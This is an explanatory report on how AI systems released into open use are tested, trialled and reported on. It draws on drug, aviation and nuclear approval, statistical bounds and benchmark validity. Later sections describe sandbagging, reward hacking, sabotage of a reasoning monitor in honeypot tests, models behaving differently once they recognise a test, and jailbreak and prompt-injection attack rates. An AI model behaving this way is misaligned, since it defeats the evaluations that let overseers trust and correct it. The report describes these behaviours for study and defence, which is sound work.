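# Testing, Trials and Public Reporting for AI Systems Entering Open Use

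## Releasing AI into open environments, and how other industries approve new technology

An open environment is a setting whose situations, users and adversaries nobody can list completely before a system goes into use. Examples include public roads, hospitals, private homes and the internet. Chess, by contrast, is a closed task because its rules fix every position that can arise. Developers now release artificial intelligence (AI) systems into open environments as driverless taxis, diagnostic aids and general-purpose chatbots, yet much of the evidence they gather beforehand comes from closed tasks. Developers, regulators and the public use testing, trials and public reporting to find out whether a system that does well on closed tasks also works safely in open environments.

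Medical chatbots show how test results can differ from results with real users. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. An exam question supplies the relevant symptoms and has one right answer, but a person at home does not know which symptoms matter, may leave some out, and must then decide what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants were asked to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its usual methods, mostly internet search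 or existing knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

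Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but they mixed it with wrong ones, and users often failed to pick it out. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which users' success rates were below 20%. All three models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots fail. Still, the exam could not have revealed the problem because it did not involve users.

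Anyone who wants to release a system like this has to settle what to test, how to structure a trial and what to report.

The tests a system needs depend on its *operating conditions*, the places, uses and circumstances in which its maker says it should work. (Engineers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain; it might be certain streets of one city in dry weather.) A *laboratory test* checks the system on prepared tasks or prompts, away from real use. It is cheap and repeatable, but it covers only the situations its writers thought of.

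Trials come closer to real use. A *silent trial*, or shadow mode, runs the system on live inputs but withholds its outputs from the people who would act on them, so its mistakes harm no one. A *randomised trial*, such as the one Bean and colleagues ran, assigns people, sites or tasks by chance to use the system or not, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to use it. Before a trial starts, investigators need to choose an *endpoint*, the outcome by which they will judge it. If the outcome that matters is slow or hard to observe, they may use a *surrogate endpoint*, an easier measure that stands in for it, such as a chatbot's accuracy in place of a patient's health. A *staged release* extends the system to larger groups or areas, with a decision at each step to continue, pause or withdraw. A *stopping rule* is a result, set in advance, that halts the release.

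A count of incidents means little unless it is divided by *exposure data*, such as the number of miles, sessions or patients. These figures come from *in-service monitoring*, the systematic collection of safety data after release. AI developers often publish a *system card*, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some industries also expect a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outsiders have more reason to believe either document when an *independent evaluator*, who neither built the system nor profits from its release, has also tested it.

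### The trouble with unforeseen situations

In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) urged their fellow computer scientists to work on the near-term risks of letting computers make high-stakes decisions. The first risk they discussed was ordinary software errors. They argued that AI needs testing and validation like the careful checks engineers already carry out on autopilot and spacecraft software, but they saw two obstacles. Machine learning derives a system's behaviour from example data instead of from rules that a programmer writes, which makes proper behaviour hard to guarantee. Vehicles, home robots and cloud services must also perform well when they receive surprising or confusing inputs. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested running a second process that compares the system's behaviour with the designer's intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm when needed. They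 cautioned that handing control back to a person is also difficult, because airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without a clear picture of the situation.

A decade later, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) described the difficulty more exactly. It uses the term "open worlds" for settings where any system will meet novel things, such as a new kind of vehicle or a new disease, even within its operating conditions. A maker therefore cannot escape the problem by defining those conditions narrowly, though doing so presumably helps. The system has to detect novelty and respond sensibly, and the maker has to keep collecting data, retraining and re-verifying for as long as the system is in use.

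Detection will never be perfect, because a neural network learns only the features of its inputs that it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network represents it as it would a familiar object, and the detector does not flag it.

AI systems can also fail on familiar kinds of input. Learning methods tend to reach a low average error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may therefore do worse at a veterans' hospital, where some of those rare cases are common. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and later use *distribution shift*. Some systems also learn shortcuts. One that seemed able to tell bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

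Mathematical proof would be better than testing, but the National Academies committee found that proof methods do not scale to large networks, and that it is unclear how to write "there is a car in this image" as a formal requirement. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, which cannot cover everything. The US Department of Defense (2025) accepts in a guidebook for its test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

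The committee nevertheless wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, rather than leaving safety to be investigated after accidents. It also wants something like the institutional review boards that examine research on human subjects before it starts. But if novelty is certain to arise after release, no demonstration beforehand can be complete. The National Academies report therefore also recommends continuous assessment after release. It leaves open how much proof should come before release and how much after, a question older industries have already had to answer.

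### How a drug, an airliner and a nuclear plant win approval

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the steps by which a drug reaches the American market and ask whether AI could follow them. The company tests the molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I tests for toxicity in volunteers without the disease. Phase II tests safety in patients and gives some evidence of whether the drug works. Phase III measures that directly, usually in large randomised trials. The company then submits a massive dossier, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it may sell the drug. Phase IV studies follow approval, while the agency watches for reports of harm and can change the label or take the drug off the market. Daniel Carpenter explains in Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that approval covers a particular disease, dose and method of administration.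 Two disasters did much to shape these rules. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, and Pharma's Almanac's *The End of an Era* traces mandatory animal testing to it. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, led Congress in 1962 to require proof that a drug works as well as evidence that it is safe.

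According to the National Academies report, American aircraft makers generally involve their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), early in development, whereas the car safety regulator more often comes in near the end. The aircraft company applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. They agree on which rules apply, add special conditions for features the rules don't cover, and decide how the company will show that it meets each requirement, including the target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ground tests, analysis and flight tests follow. A production certificate then covers the factory, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp distinguishes four purposes of testing: developing the design, verifying that it functions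 robustly, demonstrating compliance, and checking that the aircraft as built matches the design. For some requirements, analysis or inspection can replace a test. Accidents have repeatedly changed the system. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In response, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires makers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems and tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

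Nuclear plants in the United States have traditionally needed two licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a preliminary safety analysis before it permits construction, and a final one before it permits operation. A newer route combines the two licences, and the builder must then show, through inspections and tests specified in the licence, that the finished plant matches the approved design before it loads fuel. Under either route, operators start the reactor at very low power and raise it in steps, testing at each, which is effectively a staged release. According to *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, by Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues, some countries prescribe how to do things, while others set a limit on risk and leave the method to the designer. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and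 part of the core melted. The commission afterwards demanded better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was higher than the plant's defences allowed for. American regulators then ordered plants to prepare for events beyond those in the design, partly by keeping portable equipment. Of all the rules in these three industries, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of an open environment, because it requires operators to prepare for events that nobody has specified.

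### Strict approval and adaptive testing

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) compares these three industries with medical devices, cybersecurity, bank stress testing, genome editing and nanoscience. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how strictly AI is regulated, but it commissioned the case studies from outside experts.

Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals all rely on strict testing before release. According to the comparison, this gives strong assurance of safety but is expensive and slow to adapt. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Microsoft that trials of a high-risk medical device can take years and cost millions of dollars, which keeps small companies out. He also said that patients can come to harm when useful technology doesn't reach them. He still thinks strict testing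 is right for implanted and life-sustaining devices.

Cybersecurity and banking use tests more adaptively, and more to learn about risk than to decide who may enter the market. Judge describes bank stress tests in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The regulator supplies a bad scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment and a large fall in asset values, the bank provides its data, and the regulator's model estimates how the bank would fare. These tests depend on someone imagining the right scenario. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests in the years before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Cybersecurity relies less on foresight because outside researchers look for flaws in products already on sale and report them to the companies that can fix them, sometimes for a reward known as a bug bounty. Amanda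 Craig Deckard, who directs public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, suggested on Microsoft's podcast that this practice may have developed because software faced so little testing before sale.

Experts from all eight fields reported trade-offs between safety, efficiency and innovation, and warned that early choices are hard to undo. The pharmaceutical experts described another trade-off, between testing before approval and monitoring after it. Regulators have limited staff, and companies have the strongest incentive to test while they still need permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies, or 31%. An AI regime that copied drug approval could well have the same weakness, and it would be more serious for AI because much of what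 matters in an open environment appears only after release.

### Where the analogy strains

The day after the workshop behind the comparison, Craig Deckard's team asked which of the eight fields AI should imitate. She said on Microsoft's podcast that everyone agreed none of them applied perfectly.

One difficulty is that AI models change so often. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the experiences of thousands of patients add up to evidence about one product. Developers and their customers alter AI models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) or by building them into software that gives them new abilities, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Products that change can still be regulated. The National Academies committee points out that most safety rules already require retesting and re-certification when a manufacturer modifies a system. But such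 a rule needs a way to tell which modifications matter, and Carpenter and Ezell treat what counts as a new AI model as an unsettled question.

General-purpose models also have no single use, whereas the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease. The same chatbot drafts letters and answers questions about chest pain. At Microsoft's workshop, experts from single-purpose fields such as aviation and nuclear energy could say fairly quickly what level of risk was too high, but experts from genome editing and nanoscience could not, because the answer depended on the application. Craig Deckard concludes that developers and their customers need to test both the model and the finished product around it, and that testing practices are less established for the product.

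AI testers also know less than drug testers about what to look for. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the most advanced AI models may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. They add that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem that molecules don't present. They don't call approval unworkable, and they expect better test methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help.

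The lack of an agreed endpoint may be the hardest of these problems. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable model returned to public use with new restrictions, after being withdrawn for weeks over safety concerns. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release", referring to Fable and a delayed OpenAI model. The objection has force even for people who don't share Cato's dislike of government vetting, because a regulator who cannot say what result would count as a pass is not running a trial in the sense the FDA would recognise. Endpoints are easier to define for narrower uses. A driverless car can be judged on injuries per million miles. The endpoints for a medical chatbot can be the ones Bean and colleagues measured, whether people name a relevant condition and choose the right level of care, although both are surrogates for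 whether anyone gets better.

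## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

Even where the endpoint is clear, as with deaths per mile, somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. The simplest case is a test with no failures. A short calculation then gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. The true rate may not be zero, because a rare fault may not have appeared during the test.

### The zero-failure bound

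Call the probability of failure on any one trial p, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be very surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5% and reject any value of p that would make the clean run less likely than that. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

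(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. After 1,000, it is about 0.3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 4.6 divided by the number of trials for 99% confidence.

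Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a failure-rate limit means a system with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the limit. That probability also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

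### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Test cars would therefore have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

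The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. To have an 80% chance of passing, the cars would need to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. If one death occurs, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate, rather than just set an upper limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are safer than people is harder still. If they were 20% safer, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion. Chance can hide a smaller difference more easily, so the same 80% chance of detecting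 a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
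| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Testing a claim about injury or crash rates takes far fewer miles because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths. These rates can serve as surrogate endpoints for the death rate, although a self-driving car that has fewer minor crashes than a human driver won't necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

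Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic. They treated the human rate as known and fixed, but many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Accounting for uncertainty in the human rate would increase the miles required. A regulator could reduce them by setting an easier standard, such as showing that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner, but a company generally acquires a large fleet by opening its service to the public. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence arrives.

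### Conversations without a serious failure

The same bound applies to a chatbot, with conversations in place of miles. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations and find no serious failure, such as medical advice that could kill someone. The upper limit is then 3 in 10,000. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, as many as 30,000 could contain a serious failure without contradicting the test. The true number may be much smaller, or zero, but 10,000 conversations are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to 30 a day would take 10 million failure-free conversations, and lowering it to one a day would take 300 million.

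*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure probability by the number of queries to turn test results into expected failures. According to the paper, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in how many failures they would produce in public use. The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. The paper's strict definition includes only harmful replies. A broader one adds replies where the model should have refused but didn't, and a still broader one adds gibberish.

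Chatbot conversations are much cheaper to run than test miles, since a computer can generate thousands at once, but a person or another program has to judge each reply. If an automatic grader misses half of the serious failures, a clean result on 10,000 conversations provides only as much evidence as 5,000 graded without misses, and the upper limit on the serious failure rate doubles to 6 in 10,000.

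### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far stricter. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating it directly would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Yet the target isn't excessive. Each aircraft carries many systems at this level, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even one of them has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

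In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a still stricter case, in which a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take ten billion hours of testing on average, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

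Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. So the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing before the observer can give it an even chance of doing so for another billion.

Engineers have several ideas for avoiding such long tests, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which fixing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing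 finds the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testers therefore can't assume independence and would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as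 testing the whole system.

A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will succeed. Suppose a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and an observer initially considered every success rate equally likely. For that observer, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will fail.

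Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on DO-178, a standard for how companies develop and check software. According to Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. Their source dates from 2011, before the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved flight-control software. More generally, Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation often turn out to be wrong.

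### Counting what is known before the test

The zero-failure bound ignores what engineers know about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When failures are very rare, though, tests provide so little evidence that the answer depends mainly on the prior. Assessors who must specify a complete prior will probably include assumptions they cannot defend.

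*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets the assessor state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target", instead of a full prior distribution. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list kinds of evidence an assessor might use, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with its safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when the main software malfunctions. These can be simple enough to verify without relying on machine learning. Simulated driving and the record of similar systems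 can add to the assessor's confidence.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem. If an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, the odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires the test to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief, cars that aren't at least 100 times safer are barely more dangerous than human drivers. Such cars would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 99% for cars exactly 100 times safer. The second chance is 2.1 times the first, so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

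The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the cars meet the target, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is high for a car that has never driven on a public road, so a regulator should examine the evidence for it at least as closely as the road test. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original target, however many miles the cars drive without failure.

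A single death raises the total from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula, much more than the 435 million that the ordinary method requires. Under what is now the worst-case prior, cars that meet the target are so nearly perfect that a death in one of them is extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the tested cars do not meet it.

The same approach can apply evidence from one version of a system to the next, which matters for AI because developers change their models often. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged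 car to a new city.

Surprisingly, the last figure is more than version A needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that A had direct evidence that it met the target, whereas B has only a comparison with A in its favour. A 20% doubt about that comparison outweighs much of what A's miles could contribute. A company that wants to reuse old evidence therefore needs good reasons to believe that an update did no harm, and these may be hard to find for a retrained neural network.

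### What the records leave out

These calculations also depend on what developers record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log might record only that it failed.

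The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after one. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then an error. An assessor who takes account of the type of error needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who treats all errors alike. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of error. A single instance is then strong evidence against this monitor.

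The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real car, but they show that an assessor using a cautious method can still reach an overconfident answer if the log is not detailed enough. For a log that does not record failure types, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of types that could have occurred and using the lowest.

### Certifying AI against a stated number

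Levy and Perl propose making statistical testing part of the approval of AI systems. They complain that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without defining that level of safety numerically. Under their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer or an outside body then samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals, and repeats the procedure after any material update.

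The sampling method makes small random changes to an input, such as noise in an image, and records the network's score for its leading wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often a change would produce an error. Averaging this rate over many inputs gives a failure rate for a whole category, such as images of pedestrians. The tester adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. On small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, the method's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations.

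Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and aviation's one-in-a-billion target, as a proof of concept. They did not certify a deployed system, and probably nobody could at that level, because Hoeffding's inequality requires more than two billion billion sampled images to keep the sampling margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence. Agreement within 1% on small networks also does not show that the bell curve is accurate for one-in-a-billion events. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to older reliability models, which testers could check only at much higher failure rates.

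The scheme looks more practical for modest targets and narrow systems. For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve when the random changes are typing errors. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, although the estimates in one such test were still accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. The proposal's first stage may be its best part, because it would make an authority say publicly how many failures it is willing to accept.

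### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and that testers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another. Open use will always include some kinds of conversation that the test did not. Suppose that 1% of the public's conversations with a chatbot are of a kind missing from its 10,000 test conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the test provides no direct evidence about a million of them, and the 3 in 10,000 limit does not cover them. In Bean and colleagues' study, conversations with real users differed from the researchers' complete scenarios in this way.

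The trials also have to be independent. If testers produce 10,000 conversations by rewording 100 basic scenarios, and the chatbot handles every version of a scenario alike, they have in effect run 100 trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. Test miles on the same few streets have the same weakness. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. Confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean only that conditions have stayed easy, so it is weak evidence of how the system will cope when they change.

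The system must also stay the same during the test. When a developer fixes a failure, the repair may introduce a new fault, so the count of clean trials should strictly start again unless there is good evidence that the repair did no harm. A clean result also means little unless the developer discloses any failed attempts. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 10,000-conversation test. If a developer tests 20 slightly different versions, each with that rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

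Finally, the bound assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate for this reason. A chatbot might fail on only one prompt in ten million, but once an attacker finds that prompt, thousands of people can copy it. The failure rate in public use then depends on how hard attackers search and how quickly they share what they find, which random sampling doesn't measure.

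## Laboratory tests before release

Before release, developers sample a model's everyday behaviour and also test it for particular abilities and failures. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *red teaming*, experts try to provoke failures as an attacker would. Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, or whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. Most of these tests produce a percentage, but a good percentage means different things in different kinds of test.

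### How testers build and score them

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one. Exact matching is inexpensive and objective, and 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks in the paper's review used it at least in part. It suits only questions with one right answer, so testers judge open-ended replies with human raters or another language model, both of which make mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a program to detect cheating by AI systems that write code. In the first experiment, 22% of the submissions the program flagged were honest.

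Benchmark scores allow comparisons between models, such as which one solved more of the test problems. Any broader conclusion depends on how well those problems represent the work people will give the models.

Red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and report how many attacks succeed or how serious the results are. Developers also run standard sets of attacks, many aimed at *agents*, models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, and an attack success rate of 33% on AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. That attack success rate may be tolerable for an agent that only summarises web pages, but not for one that can send money.

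Red teamers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but their failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. The zero-failure bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and the result depends on the red teamers' skill, time and access to the model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities start from a type of harm. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. For each danger, testers work out how someone could use a model to cause harm and set a capability level at which the risk would become severe. They then give the model tasks that show whether it has reached that level. Because a low score suggests that the model is safe, testers have to make sure the score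 reflects its full ability, which they call *elicitation*. A poor prompt, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance by the model would make it look safer than it is.

Misconduct tests give a model an opportunity to do something its developer forbids. One design is the *honeypot*, named after the decoy systems that security engineers use to catch intruders. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes honeypots that use coding tasks in real internal research software. The task gives the model a chance to sabotage a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads models' reasoning. A model doing its job would have no reason to touch the safeguard. If the model sabotages it, the testers have found a problem, but a pass is evidence only about that particular situation.

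### Tests that miss what they name

A benchmark has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from tests. In a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 29 experts examined benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in almost every one.

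About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example, since a model that refuses every request might score perfectly while being useless to a patient who needs to know whether to call an ambulance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available data. Such data can have quirks that are easy to miss. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

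A score can also depend on skills that the benchmark isn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as a computer-readable list, and a model may fail because it gets the format wrong, even when the content of its answer is correct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow a format separately.

The exact percentages may be unreliable, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They also may not hold for newer papers or companies' private tests, since the review covers only academic papers up to 2024. The general finding is still hard to dismiss. Medical licensing exams, which chatbots pass easily, are a familiar example.

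### Faulty questions and small samples

Even a well-designed benchmark can contain bad questions. If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. This risk grows when benchmark writers reuse old material, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review took data from existing ones. Agents that can search the web may find the answers there.

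Other questions have wrong answers in the key. τ-bench, a popular benchmark, has agents act as customer service staff who change bookings and issue refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When they removed those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. The agents also looked better at judging their own work, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked as overconfident mistakes.

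Removing the errors left only 26 tasks. An agent that completes 20 of them scores 77%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 89%. An agent that completes 17 might be just as good. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to less than three percentage points either way. Running the same tasks several times would not add new kinds of customer. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published rankings of models probably include differences due to chance.

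### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and they may behave well only because they have noticed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would measure a misconduct rate of 1% instead of 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

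Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes how Gemini, Google's family of models, behaved in contrived situations. Gemini avoided unethical actions when it reasoned that its behaviour was being tested, but acted more unethically when it took the situation for a puzzle testing its abilities, or for a simulation or role-play without real consequences. A bad result in an artificial test may therefore exaggerate the danger. Testers can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed margin, because they don't know in advance whether it will make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

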